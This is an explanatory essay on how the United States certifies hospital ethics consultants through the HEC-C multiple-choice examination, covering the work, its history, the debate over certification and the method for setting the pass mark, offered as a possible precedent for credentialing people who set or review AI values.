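# Certifying Healthcare Ethics Consultants as a Precedent for Credentialing People Who Set or Review AI Values

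## What do healthcare ethics consultants do, and what does it mean to certify them?

Healthcare ethics consultants help patients, families and staff with uncertainty or conflict about values in a patient's care. Most American hospitals offer this service. Most consultants are doctors, nurses, social workers and chaplains who also have other jobs, and a small number are professional ethicists. Since 2018, consultants who pass a multiple-choice examination have been able to use the title Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified, or HEC-C. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the field's professional society, wrote the competency standards and funds the certification. A body within ASBH, the Healthcare Ethics Consultant Certification Commission ("the Commission"), runs the HEC-C and decides its rules.

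Companies that build AI systems now employ people to write down the values those systems should follow, and other people review or audit the results. There are proposals to give these people a credential. How far the certification of hospital ethics consultants can guide those proposals depends first on what the consultants do.

### The work

A surgeon who explains an operation and asks for consent makes ethical decisions, as any conscientious clinician does. A consultant, according to ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C) Examination Candidate Handbook* (2020), has a distinct job, assigned by an institution, of responding to ethical questions that other people raise. ASBH infers from this that the job needs its own set of competencies. Consultants may work in a teaching hospital, a hospice, a nursing home or a home-care agency.

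In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old man has spent three weeks on a ventilator after a severe stroke. He cannot communicate and has no advance directive, a document that states a person's wishes about future treatment or names someone to decide for them. His daughter, his closest relative, wants treatment to continue. The intensive care team thinks that he has almost no chance of regaining awareness and that further ventilation is inappropriate. A nurse asks for an ethics consultation.

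A consultation usually begins with a request, followed by an assessment of the request, an ethical "workup", a recommendation, a written record and perhaps some follow-up. Leslie, Cherry and colleagues (2016) describe this sequence for the United States in *Domains of quality for clinical ethics case consultation*, but warn that practice varies a great deal. A consultation can be anything from a phone call to a meeting between the family and a whole committee. In the ventilator case, a consultant would read the chart, ask the doctors how sure they are of the prognosis, and ask the daughter what her father used to say about illness and dependence. The consultant would probably then bring the two sides together for a meeting.

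*Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of what happens in practice. It drew a random sample of 600 general hospitals and sought answers from the person most involved in ethics at each. Between March 2017 and September 2018, 462 hospitals took part, and 372 of them answered the detailed online questionnaire. A small team usually handled cases at 65% of hospitals, a single consultant at 19% and a full committee at 16%. Of the consultation services, 93% often or always examined the patient's record, 91% often or always spoke one to one with clinical staff, and 70% often or always spoke one to one with patients or family members.

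Ethics consultants give advice. Averaged across services, they recommended a single best course of action in 46% of cases, described a range of acceptable actions in 50%, and made no recommendation in 4%. For the man on the ventilator, a single recommendation might be to continue treatment for ten days, get a second neurological opinion, and then meet again. A range might include that plan, a move to comfort care, and a transfer to another hospital. Consultants made an entry in the patient's medical record in 81% of cases, more often a detailed account than a brief note.

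Case work is only part of the job. Danis, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals*, used the same survey to study hospitals' wider ethics programmes and found that 77% were responsible for teaching ethics to all staff. Many also review hospital policies.

### Who decides

The consultant does not decide whether the ventilator stays on. A patient who can make decisions may refuse treatment. If he can't make decisions, state law determines who speaks for him. This surrogate would ordinarily be an adult child if he has no spouse, guardian or appointed agent. The daughter should choose what her father would have chosen or, if nobody can tell, what is in his interests. The attending physician judges which treatments are medically appropriate. If the daughter and the physician cannot agree, hospital policy may provide a further procedure, and a court may make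 the final decision. States differ on whether doctors may withdraw life support over a surrogate's objection.

ASBH's own model, ethics facilitation, fits this division of authority because the consultant helps the parties reach a decision within the range of ethically acceptable options and does not impose personal values. The consultant's advice can still carry weight. Every later doctor can read a recommendation in the chart, and a daughter who disagrees with the hospital may find it hard to oppose its ethicist too.

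A patient may not know that someone has requested an ethics consultation about her care. At every hospital with an active service in the survey by Fox and colleagues, anyone involved in a case could request a consultation, and almost none (0.2%) required permission from the patient or surrogate first. This open access protects nurses who fear displeasing a senior doctor. But only 25% of services required staff to notify the patient or surrogate beforehand, down from 59% in 2000, while 55% required notice to the attending physician. Some of the people with the most at stake in a consultant's competence therefore have no say in whether a consultant becomes involved, or which one.

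### Why hospitals have the service

Ethics consultation began in the 1970s, when intensive care, organ transplantation and life-support machines gave doctors choices they had not faced before (Faihs, *Clinical Ethics Consultation*). The best-known early dispute concerned Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state whose father wanted her ventilator removed. Her case reached the New Jersey Supreme Court in 1976. According to *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for* (Wasserman, Brummett and Navin, 2023), the court directed hospitals to set up ethics committees that could resolve such cases before they came to court.

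Ethics committees went from rare to normal in American hospitals in about fifteen years. Leslie and colleagues cite a study that found them in only 1% of hospitals in 1983, and others that put the share above 90% by 1998. The 90% figure may be high. The American Medical Association's *Ethics Consultation* (1997) gave 66 to 70%, based on recent surveys, but noted that informal estimates were much higher.

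Part of the push came from the Joint Commission, a private body that inspects and accredits hospitals. In 1992 it began requiring a "mechanism" for dealing with ethical issues in patient care. It did not require a consultation service or a qualified consultant, but a service became the usual way to comply, especially in larger institutions. The wording changed in 2023. The Joint Commission's *Requirement for addressing ethical issues* obliged hospitals to have a process through which staff, patients and families could address ethical issues or issues prone to conflict.

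Enforcement seems to have been light. In the trade article *The Joint Commission's Updated Ethics Standards Spark Debate*, Cynthia Barnard, a vice president of quality at Northwestern Memorial HealthCare, recalled that in 30 years of inspections, inspectors usually did not raise ethics and occasionally checked that a process existed and that people could reach it. This is one hospital system's experience, but the requirement gave inspectors little else to check.

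It is less clear whether this duty still applies, because the Joint Commission has since rewritten its hospital standards, effective January 2026. In the version dated 30 September 2025, the standard on ethical principles no longer includes the 2023 sentence. It contains only two duties, both about telling certain residents what services they may have to pay for. The American Society for Health Care Engineering's *Joint Commission Standards Receive Significant Updates* counts 714 deleted requirements and describes the change as consolidation under broader headings, so the duty may still exist under another heading.

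### Who does the work, and how often

Neither the court nor the Joint Commission settled who should staff these services. Ellen Fox led a first national survey in 1999–2000, and its results alarmed many bioethicists. The later survey repeated 16 of its questions, so the answers can be compared across almost two decades.

| Fox and colleagues: U.S. general hospitals | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with a consultation service | 81% | 86.3% |
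| People who did consultations in a year (estimate) | 29,000 | 27,000 |
| Case consultations in a year (estimate) | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| Median case consultations per service | 3 | 3 |
| Practitioners with a bioethics fellowship or graduate degree | 5% | 8% |
| Practitioners who learned under formal, direct supervision | 41% | 40.3% |
| Practitioners who learned independently | 45% | 41.3% |
| Hospitals that formally evaluated their service | 28% | 19.1% |

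About 27,000 people do this work in a given year, and about 8% of them have completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. The rise from 5% to 8% was not statistically significant. Few of these people would call ethics their profession. Physicians and nurses each made up a little under a quarter of practitioners, while philosophers accounted for 2.8% and people whom the respondents described as ethicists or bioethicists for 2.0%.

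Most also get little practice. The typical service handled three cases in the year before the survey, two-thirds handled six or fewer, and 14% handled none. One service reported 750. The national total nearly doubled between the surveys, but almost all the growth came from large hospitals. The median rose from 15 cases a year to 32 at hospitals with 500 or more beds, and stayed at one at those with fewer than 100. Dividing 68,000 cases evenly among 27,000 people gives about two and a half each. The average person takes part in more than that because several people usually share a case, but a volunteer in a small rural hospital could serve for years without seeing a dispute like the one over the ventilator. Danis and colleagues report that hospitals with fewer than 100 beds most often named underuse as their ethics programme's greatest challenge.

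These figures rely on the memory of one informant per hospital, who may not have known which colleagues held a bioethics degree. The smallest hospitals, which make up half the national total, contributed only 16 active services to the analysis. Such errors could shift the percentages by some points, but they would hardly change the finding that ethics consultation is an occasional duty for people trained in something else rather than a specialist occupation.

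Some people also do this work as a specialist occupation. In late 2020, Wasserman and colleagues surveyed 133 consultants, mainly through an email list affiliated with ASBH. Respondents averaged 16 years of experience and between eight and nine consultations a month. About half had clinical ethics as a professional role, and 62% worked in large cities. People who join such a list and answer questions about their pay are not a representative sample of the 27,000. Still, they show how widely practice varies, and a single credential has to make sense for both a salaried ethicist with a hundred cases a year and a chaplain with two.

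### What a certificate says

Everyday speech runs together several kinds of approval that differ in what they permit and whom they cover.

A licence is legal permission to do something. Driving on a public road without one is illegal, however well a person drives. The doctor who manages the ventilator needs a licence to practise medicine, and the nurse who called for the consultation needs one to practise nursing.

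Certification is a professional body's statement, valid for a limited time, that a person has met a set standard. It is voluntary, and people without it may still do the work. Many American car mechanics, for example, take voluntary tests in brakes or engines and display the badge, but in most states an uncertified mechanic may legally do the same repairs, and customers decide how much the badge matters. The HEC-C works the same way, so a hospital may send an uncertified consultant to the daughter's meeting. ASBH describes certification as a voluntary process that measures an individual against predetermined standards of knowledge, skills or competencies and leads to a credential that the holder must renew.

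Accreditation applies to an organisation or a programme. An agency that accredits a university approves the institution but does not assess individual graduates. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, can treat that accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets Medicare's conditions. Fox and colleagues mention proposals from bioethicists to accredit whole ethics consultation services, on the model of the boards that review research on human subjects, and another to accredit the programmes that train consultants.

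A certificate of course completion is the most limited kind of credential. It records that someone took a course, and it never expires. Whether anyone tested what they learned depends on the course. Universities award such certificates in medical ethics, some after demanding simulated consultations, and a patient's relative could easily mistake one for certification.

The choice among licensing, accreditation and certification matters in practice to the family in the ventilator case. A licence would keep unqualified people out of the meeting, but it would also leave many small hospitals with nobody to send. Accreditation would affect how the service runs, including whether someone must tell the daughter that a consultation is under way. The HEC-C certifies an individual, so if a team of four handles the case, three of them may have no credential.

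## Why did the field move from voluntary guidelines to an examination?

The first national standards for ethics consultants came with advice against certifying anyone. In the mid-1990s two bioethics societies, the Society for Health and Human Values and the Society for Bioethics Consultation, set up a task force to consider whether consultants needed standards and credentials. Stuart Youngner, president of the Society for Bioethics Consultation, said in Relias Media's *Ethics consultations come under increasing scrutiny* that consultation had become a reality in hospitals, and that this was part of the reason to consider standards for the work and for consultants' training. The task force published *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultation* in 1998, the year the two societies merged with a third to form ASBH.

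The report listed the skills, knowledge and character traits that consultation requires. The skills included identifying the kind of value conflict in a case, running a meeting, and explaining one party's views to another. *Principles and procedures of medical ethics case consultation* (Banerjee and Kuschner) lists nine areas of knowledge, including moral reasoning, health care systems, local hospital policy and health law. The traits included patience, compassion, humility and integrity. In the ventilator case, a consultant would have to know who may speak for the father under state law, and would need the patience to hear his daughter out. The task force also recognised that consultants could abuse their power in a hospital. It wanted them to disclose relationships that might bias them and to withdraw from cases where they had a conflicting role (Tarzian and Wocial, 2015, *A Code of Ethics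 for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*).

Hospitals could adopt this list or ignore it, and the task force did not want to turn it into a credential. Anita Tarzian, a nurse and ethics consultant who later led the report's revision, told Medical Ethics Advisor (*ASBH task force develops revision to the core competencies*) that the task force feared certification would make consultation a profession and displace people who were already doing it. It also feared that certification would "squelch diversity" by favouring a certain type of specialist, perhaps someone with a PhD in ethics and no clinical background. *Ethics for Ethicists?* (Yarmolinsky, 2016) likewise attributes the decision largely to the field's mix of disciplines.

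### How ASBH changed its mind

ASBH voted in 2006 to revise the report. Tarzian, then the society's secretary, had noticed how old it was and thought much had changed since its publication. More hospitals had ethics services, and some state laws relied on them to keep disputes out of court. Ellen Fox's first national survey, published in 2007, showed that few consultants had formal training in ethics. Tarzian said concern about unqualified consultants was growing.

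In 2009 the board asked a new committee, Clinical Ethics Consultation Affairs, to explore certifying individuals and accrediting training programmes. According to the committee's minutes, ASBH's *Clinical Ethics Consultation Affairs (CECA) Committee Agenda October 18, 2009* (2009), members agreed that poor consultation was a problem, although one raised the lack of data on outcomes. A member speaking for community hospitals said that consultation was the only hospital activity that could harm people but did not require those doing it to show they were competent. He added that physicians acting as ethics consultants often gave medical opinions instead.

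The committee decided to certify individuals first because consultants' backgrounds were so diverse. Members also doubted the training programmes. One said that no American graduate programme in bioethics then produced competent consultants, and another saw a conflict of interest in letting programmes vouch for their own graduates. A third suggested that if a standard for individuals came first, the programmes would adjust their teaching to meet it.

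The committee planned to give the credential only to advanced consultants. People with basic skills would get teaching materials and perhaps a test of ethics literacy, which the committee did not want to call certification. For advanced consultants, members agreed that a "knowledge test alone is insufficient" and considered adding supervised practice, a portfolio of cases, and simulated consultations with actors playing patients.

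A year later the committee advised the board to invite proposals from testing companies and look for start-up money. Some people had asked whether ASBH's members should vote on certification, but the committee agreed that the decision belonged to the board, according to ASBH's *CECA Committee In-Person Meeting Minutes* (2010). The board accepted the report but would not commit to a date. Mark Kuczewski, then ASBH's president, told Medical Ethics Advisor (*ASBH goes forward with CEC certification*, 2010) that the field now agreed certification was coming, and that the question was whether ASBH should provide it. He said hospitals wanted assurance of the quality of everyone who worked in them, and for-profit companies were already preparing their own credentials.

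The second edition of the *Core Competencies*, published in 2011, endorsed professional standards for consultants, which Yarmolinsky calls a reversal. Everyone who took part in consultations now needed basic knowledge and skills, and anyone who worked alone or led a team needed advanced ones. But the new edition did not call for certification. Andrew Courtwright, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, said in the trade article *Updated core competencies for consults are important milestone for bioethics* that this omission was its most notable feature, since nothing ensured that consultants met the competencies. According to *An Introduction*, a critical essay on the second edition, only sixty of ASBH's roughly 1,600 members had commented on it.

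ASBH then adopted a code of ethics and tried quality attestation, a scheme that judged consultants by a portfolio of their work. By spring 2017 it had also completed market research and a role delineation study, a survey of what consultants do and need to know. In July the board agreed to appoint the Commission, according to the society's recruitment notice, *Call for HCEC Certification Commission Members* (2017). The Commission opened applications in June 2018, and 138 candidates took the first examination that November (Bruce, Feudtner and colleagues, *Developing, Administering, and Scoring the Healthcare Ethics Consultant Certification Examination*).

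The certification differed from what the committee had imagined in 2009. Candidates took a multiple-choice test, with no assessment of how they handled a family meeting. The Commission's members defended this choice in Antommaria, Feudtner and colleagues (2020), *The Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program*. They argued that other formats made it hard to test everyone on the same content and grade them consistently, and that in-person assessment would have cost candidates more. The programme also had to cover its costs from fees and ASBH's support. The entry requirements were modest for a credential the committee had meant for advanced consultants. In ASBH's survey, most respondents' highest degree was a bachelor's, so the Commission made that the minimum, together with 400 hours of experience.

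ASBH circulated a draft of the third edition of the *Core Competencies* in 2024 and was selling the finished book by the time it opened registration for its October 2025 conference. The title now refers to healthcare ethics *consultants* instead of *consultation*. ASBH explained in the draft that it changed the word because the book would also cover work on a hospital's organisational ethics, which consultants do but which is not consultation.

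### The case for certifying

Supporters of certification argued mainly that it would protect patients. "It's a patient safety issue," Joseph Fins, a former ASBH president, said in *ASBH to address lack of national standard for ethics consultation*. Consultants can read medical records and meet families in crisis, and their advice may affect whether treatment continues. Yet most people who do this work are unregulated, Fins observed in Relias Media's *Is individual qualified to perform clinical ethics consults?*, so nobody really knows how good they are. In an interview with Medical Ethics Advisor, Tia Powell, a physician who directed a bioethics centre in New York, compared consultants with the staff who draw blood, who must document their training, work under supervision and have their work reviewed.

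The daughter in the ventilator case could not easily judge the consultant. If the consultant wrongly told her that the doctors' view of the prognosis settled the matter, she might stop asking for what her father would have wanted. A consultant who knew the rules on surrogate decisions would be less likely to make that mistake, and an examination can at least test whether consultants know those rules.

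This argument relied on the lack of checks rather than on a record of injuries. The 2009 minutes include no count of patients harmed by bad consultations, and Youngner said in 2013 that no robust method existed for measuring what consultations achieve. The worry about untrained people in a high-stakes role was reasonable, but ASBH had little evidence on whether certification would reduce the harm when the programme began.

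Consultants also hoped a credential would win them recognition. In Relias Media's *Ethicists View HEC-C as One Step Toward Professionalization*, an ethicist at Allina Health, a hospital system where three colleagues had earned the HEC-C, said the credential would show their value to leaders "in terms they understand". A hospital executive who cannot judge an ethical analysis can still check whether its author has a certificate. If hospitals came to expect the certificate, consultants would have a better argument for paid time and permanent posts, which could give patients better-prepared consultants.

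### The case against, and the replies

Some critics suspected that certification would mainly benefit the consultants. The lawyer Giles Scofield is the writer most closely associated with the charge that professionalisation serves the professionals' own interests. Tarzian and Wocial cite him among the critics who faulted bioethicists for failing to examine the ethics of their own field. Kuczewski also saw the danger, and said in 2010 that a professional society often starts a certification programme but must then give it some independence, so that it is "not simply protecting self-interest".

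The bioethicist Craig Klugman was more worried about the effect on the field. In *Certifying Clinical Ethics*, written after the programme's launch, he predicted that the programme would help split bioethics into specialties, each with its own certificate. A candidate for ASBH office had already proposed a certificate for clinical research ethics. Klugman also feared that a single standard would favour some kinds of training over others and narrow a field that had drawn on philosophy, law, nursing, religion and literature. Hospitals already liked to hire physician-ethicists, who can bring in money by treating patients, and the cost of certification might push clinical ethics further towards becoming a medical subspecialty.

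Klugman also doubted that hospitals would care about the credential. Public health had introduced a national examination in 2008, and by one report more than 6,000 people had taken it by May 2018, but he could not find a job advertisement that required it. Hospitals cannot bill insurers for an ethics consultation, so they have less reason to pay for checking an ethicist's credentials than a surgeon's. This objection is in tension with his fears about lost variety, because a certificate that employers ignore will not drive many philosophers or chaplains out of the work.

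Tarzian and Wocial replied that medicine, and more recently chaplaincy and palliative care, had faced the same difficulties as they developed. That makes the worry common, but not necessarily mistaken. Yarmolinsky notes that the American Medical Association's code of 1847 was part of a strategy to separate scientifically trained physicians from "charlatans". Exclusion was therefore part of the code's purpose, though patients may well have benefited from it.

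A better reply, from Antommaria and colleagues, is that certification, unlike a licence, cannot exclude anyone by itself. Because the degree requirement is low, nurses and social workers can take the examination as well as people with doctorates. Kuczewski had expected a certified consultant to lead a team whose other members need not be certified, so a hospital could keep its volunteers.

But some of the programme's planners hoped it would not stay entirely voluntary. One member of the 2009 committee suggested that even a small programme might lead the Joint Commission or the American Hospital Association to require at least one certified consultant in every hospital. A small hospital whose ethics team was a chaplain and two nurses would then have to get one of them certified or find someone from outside. An uncertified chaplain could still attend a meeting about a patient's ventilator,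 but might no longer be able to lead it.

### Professional interest or public need?

The sociologist John Evans's 2012 history of bioethics, which Frush and Curlin (2026) summarise in *Who am I to Say?*, offers a way to test these explanations against each other. Evans argues that a profession needs "jurisdiction", or publicly recognised authority over a set of problems, and gains it by claiming a system of abstract knowledge that outsiders lack. Physicians had largely unchallenged authority over medical ethics for about a century before the 1960s, but lost it after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. A group of liberal theologians briefly took their place, until bioethicists displaced them with a method based on four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice.

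Where people disagree about morality, they have reason to distrust moral experts. Evans argues that bioethicists protected their position by promising to base their advice on the values of the patient or the public rather than their own. Consultants who practice ethics facilitation make the same promise. An examination suits their position because it suggests that they share a body of knowledge that people can learn and outsiders can check, whatever the consultants' own moral views.

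Much of the record fits Evans's account. Kuczewski wanted ASBH to act partly because commercial rivals might act first, and he said that ASBH had the expertise. The 2009 committee's tasks included working out how to "make hospitals value HCEC certification", and in 2010 it agreed to pursue ideas for increasing demand for good consultation. When ASBH recruited for the Commission, it looked for clinical ethics consultants who would reflect the interests of the general public. ASBH was building a market for its credential as well as answering a demand. Kuczewski described hospitals as wanting quality assurance in general, and these documents hardly mention patients asking for certified ethicists.

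Self-interest explains the early history less well. In 1998 the field's leaders could have recommended a credential that would have raised their own standing, but they decided against it to protect colleagues from other disciplines. Fox's first survey had also found a real gap in training, and the committee member from the community hospitals was describing colleagues who might do harm rather than competitors.

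The choice of a voluntary examination reveals more than the motives people gave, and it suggests that protecting patients from the weakest consultants was not the main aim. The obvious place to start would have been the small hospitals where people handle a case or two a year, but a voluntary examination is poorly suited to reaching them. One member of the 2009 committee asked, "Who would come?" and answered, "People like those in the room." Kenneth Berkowitz, an ethicist at the Veterans Health Administration, suggested accrediting whole services, which would have covered the volunteers too. The committee's 2010 report left this out, and the minutes listed it as something to consider later.

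Public need therefore explains why ASBH thought it had to act, but professional interest better explains why it started with a credential for committed practitioners. The limits of ASBH's power also help explain that choice. ASBH could not license anyone or make hospitals submit to inspection, and the 2009 committee recognised that it could not make certification mandatory. But a professional society could write an examination and offer it to anyone willing to pay.

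## What does the examination test, and how is the pass mark set?

In 2021 anyone with a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of clinical ethics experience in the previous four years could take the HEC-C examination. It cost $650, or $450 for members of ASBH. Candidates had three hours to answer 110 multiple-choice questions, some of which followed a short case. They could sit the examination at a test centre or at home with a supervisor watching by webcam. Only 100 of the questions counted towards the score. The other ten were on trial, and candidates could not tell which they were. Anyone who failed could pay to try again in the next testing period, with no limit on attempts.

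ASBH set out these rules in its handbook for the May 2021 examination, and some arrangements have changed since then. Chaplaincy Innovation Lab's *Ethics Training* lists November as the testing month for 2026 and Meazure Learning as the company that reports the scores, which Scantron did in 2021. The content seems to have changed less, since the four abilities listed on ASBH's current web page for the credential, *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program*, match the four content areas of the 2021 examination.

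### Why the entry requirements are low

ASBH surveyed ethics consultants in 2016 and 2017, before it committed to certification. Alexander Kon, then its president-elect, said in *ASBH to address lack of national standard for ethics consultation* that the society had sent surveys to all known and potential consultants in the country. One part covered their daily work. Another measured their interest in a certificate, so the board could judge whether a programme would be financially sustainable.

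Higher degrees were scarce among respondents, so the Commission required only a bachelor's. Most respondents also did consultation part-time. About 75% spent a quarter of their time or less on it, and 58% did ten or fewer formal consultations a year, according to Antommaria and colleagues. Requirements modelled on salaried ethicists at teaching hospitals would have excluded most of these people, which the Commission thought would be unfair to consultants in other settings and to their patients.

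The experience requirement of 400 hours over four years averages 100 hours a year, or about two hours a week. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-hour week on consultation would meet it in 40 weeks. A volunteer at a typical hospital with three cases a year would find it much harder, because she would need to spend more than 33 hours on each of her twelve cases over the four years.

A chaplain who has spent most of her hours on an ethics committee's policy work might qualify if work other than consultation counts. The Commission chose not to define a consultation or to require a minimum number of them. The handbook's list of requirements includes "clinical ethics experience" related to the examination's content, which covers reviewing hospital policy and evaluating the ethics service. Its audit rules, however, refer to 400 hours of "healthcare ethics consultation". The chaplain's experience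 might meet the first description but not the second.

Applicants name a supervisor or colleague who can confirm their experience. Staff review every application and audit a random 10% by requesting an official transcript and contacting the supervisor or colleague. For most applicants, staff therefore rely largely on the applicant's honesty about the 400 hours.

Antommaria and colleagues acknowledge that there was little evidence linking consultants' degrees or caseloads to the quality of their work. The Commission could learn from the survey who was doing the job, but not how well they did it. Requiring a master's degree or 50 cases would have looked more demanding, but the evidence for it was no better. Because the entry requirements are low, they do little to separate good consultants from poor ones, so the Commission must rely almost entirely on the examination to do this.

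### From the job to the content outline

The Commission used ASBH's role delineation study to decide what to test, on the principle that a test for a job should cover what people in that job do. Kon said the certification needed the study to meet the standards of the organisations that certify such programmes. One of these, the National Commission for Certifying Agencies, has since accredited the HEC-C, according to the *Certification* page of O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of occupations.

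The Commission and a group of consultants identified the job's main tasks through interviews, surveys, observation and group discussions, and sorted them into four domains. Consultants then rated each domain for its importance and for how often the work came up, and the Commission divided the questions among the domains in proportion to their combined ratings. The examination has 100 scored questions, so each percentage below is also the approximate number of scored questions in that domain.

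| Domain | Weight in 2021 | Number of tasks | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 32% | 7 | Gather medical and legal facts; identify the central ethical question; consider how one's own values might affect the case |
| Analysis | 28% | 5 | Apply law, hospital policy and professional codes; identify a range of ethically acceptable options; offer recommendations |
| Process | 27% | 18 | Run formal meetings; respond to strong emotions; write in the patient's record |
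| Evaluation and quality improvement | 13% | 8 | Get feedback; look for repeated problems in one unit; recommend policy changes |

In the ventilator case, reading the chart and asking the daughter about her father's views would be assessment. Working out whether the hospital could acceptably keep him on the ventilator, take him off it or transfer him would be analysis. The meeting between the daughter and the doctors would be process. If this were the fourth such dispute in the same intensive care unit that year, noticing the pattern would belong to the last domain.

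Some people questioned whether the examination should cover evaluation. Antommaria and colleagues replied that about 75% of respondents to ASBH's workforce survey performed every task in that domain, and that respondents rated its importance highly. They also noted that a comparable topic makes up 11 to 13% of Step 3 of the American medical licensing examination. But the 75% figure is hard to reconcile with the national survey by Fox and colleagues, in which only 19.1% of hospitals formally evaluated their ethics service. The two surveys asked different things, and a consultant can collect feedback without a formal evaluation. Still, the gap suggests that committed consultants in active services were more likely to answer ASBH's survey. If so, the content outline describes their work better than that of a volunteer who sees three cases a year.

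The outline also lists 63 "knowledge statements", short descriptions of what a consultant should know. One covers moral reasoning, including its theories, methods and concepts. Another 31 cover topics in healthcare ethics such as informed consent, organ donation and decisions by surrogates. The rest cover local hospitals and their policies (12), clinical matters (10), health care systems (5) and health law (4). Each question must relate to one of the tasks and one of these statements.

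Moral reasoning therefore has a single line in the outline, the same as the medical records system. More than one question in 63 may involve it, because the weights apply to the four domains rather than to individual statements, and a question about a surrogate's decision may also require some moral reasoning. The list shows that the examination covers much more than moral philosophy, so someone with a doctorate in that subject could fail for not knowing how hospitals work.

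A national examination also has trouble testing local knowledge, because the rules on surrogates and on disputes about treatment vary by state and hospital. A question about one state's statute would be unfair to candidates from other states. The examination is more likely to test whether candidates know that state law matters and where it fits into a decision, so a consultant could pass and still give the daughter the wrong rule.

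### Writing and checking a question

Question writers work under an examination committee, which reports to the Commission. Bruce and colleagues show a "firewall" between this group and ASBH's other committees, including Clinical Ethics Consultation Affairs, which had first planned the certification. That committee later wrote a 50-question practice examination. According to ASBH's *HEC-C Study Resources*, the committee used the public content outline and reading list, so buying the practice test does not give candidates a look at the real one.

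Several experts in the field review each new question, and the testing company then checks the question's form. A wrong answer should resemble the right one in length, vocabulary and grammar, so that a good test-taker can't spot the right answer without knowing any ethics.

The writer must also justify the correct answer by citing a standard work. The 2021 handbook recommends 14 core references, three of them published by ASBH. The list includes *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, the textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress that set out the four principles, a guide to mediation, and a critical care society's policy statement on potentially inappropriate treatment. Some critics objected that the list had not come from a formal consensus process, and Antommaria and colleagues said the Commission might look for a better way to choose the references.

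Relying on standard works makes the examination's answers easier to defend, but the answers can become outdated as the books age. ASBH's study page, which advertises a review course for October 2026, still lists the 2011 edition of the *Core Competencies* as a core resource, although ASBH has been selling a newer edition since 2025. A consultant who follows recent debates could in principle be marked wrong for an answer that reflects newer thinking.

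After each examination, the testing company analyses how candidates answered every question. Among other things, it checks whether people who scored high on the whole test did better on a particular question than people who scored low. If 90% of the top-scoring third and 50% of the bottom third choose the answer in the key, the question separates the two groups well. If only 40% of the top third and 60% of the bottom third choose it, the question or the key may be flawed.

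Experts review the questions that perform badly. They may keep a question unchanged if they think one answer is clearly correct, drop it if it is ambiguous, or accept two answers if they decide both are correct. Candidates had complained about questions that asked what they would do first, and Antommaria and colleagues said the Commission would act if such questions performed poorly.

Antommaria and colleagues present these checks as ways to find faulty questions, but the checks probably also remove many contested moral ones. Suppose a question asks whether the hospital should stop the ventilator over the daughter's objection. One standard work may support stopping after a fair review, while another gives more weight to the family's wishes, so the reviewers may disagree before any candidate sees the question. If it does reach the examination, able candidates may split evenly, and the experts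 may then discard it or accept both answers. A question about what the daughter should do if she knows her father's wishes is much more likely to pass the checks, because the textbooks agree that she should follow them and people who have read the textbooks will usually choose that answer.

The checks do not remove all moral content. The view that a daughter should follow her father's wishes rather than her own is a moral position, though a widely shared one. Experts can also keep a disputed question if they are confident of the answer. Antommaria and colleagues do not report how many questions the experts dropped or gave a second answer, so it is hard to tell how strong this tendency is.

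The statistical check is also partly circular, because it identifies able candidates by their scores on the same examination. A thoughtful consultant who rejects the standard view on many questions will get a low score, and the analysis will count her among the weak candidates. When she chooses a different answer from the high scorers, the question appears to separate able candidates from weak ones. Reviewers can't tell from the statistics alone whether a candidate disagreed after careful thought or didn't know the material.

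### Setting the pass mark

The Commission set a fixed standard, so a candidate's result does not depend on who else took the test, as it would if the examination passed the best 70%. It used a version of the Angoff method, named after the American testing expert William Angoff. A group of experts reads each question and estimates the probability that a minimally competent candidate would answer it correctly. An expert might picture 100 consultants who are only just good enough for the job and estimate how many would get the question right. The average of all the estimates, multiplied by the number of questions, gives the basic pass mark.

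Many health professions use the method. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, a study of practice tests for the Korean nursing licence, experts discussed what minimum competence meant for a nurse before rating each question. In *Chinese ICU physicians’ knowledge of antibiotic pharmacokinetics/pharmacodynamics (PK/PD)*, 20 critical care specialists used it to set the passing score on a questionnaire about how antibiotics behave in the body.

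The following invented example has three judges and five questions. Each figure is a judge's estimate of the chance that a minimally competent candidate would choose the correct answer.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who decides when a patient cannot? | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2. What should guide a surrogate who knows the patient's wishes? | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
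| 3. What should the consultant do first after a request? | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4. How does brain death differ from a vegetative state? | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 5. How should a service study repeated requests from one unit? | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| **Total** | **3.40** | **3.70** | **3.40** | **3.50** |

The averages add up to 3.5, so the pass mark is 3.5 out of 5, or 70%. A candidate can't get half a question right, so passing would require four correct answers. On an examination with 100 scored questions and the same average, the basic pass mark would be 70.

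The pass mark depends on who the judges are. Judge B expects more of a minimally competent consultant than the other two. If someone with B's estimates replaced Judge A, the pass mark would rise to 3.6. A panel of full-time ethicists from large hospitals might well set a higher standard than a panel of nurses who do a few consultations a year, even if both panels followed the method correctly.

The Commission then makes a statistical adjustment for measurement error. A person who would average 70 over many versions of the test might score 67 on a bad day. Lowering the pass mark from 70 to 67 would fail fewer competent people, but it would also pass more people who fell short. Raising it would do the opposite and give more weight to protecting patients. The handbook mentions the adjustment but not its size or direction.

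The examination has several versions, for security, and some are slightly harder than others. A statistical procedure called equating corrects for this. One common technique is to put some of the same questions on two versions. If two groups of candidates do equally well on the shared questions, but one group scores three marks lower on the rest, that group probably had a harder test. A pass mark of 70 on the easier version might correspond to 67 on the harder one.

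The testing company then converts the number of correct answers to a common scale, on which the pass score is always 500. In this example, 70 correct answers on the easier version and 67 on the harder one would both become 500. A score of 500 means that the candidate just met the standard, not that she got half the questions right.

### What the pass mark can and cannot show

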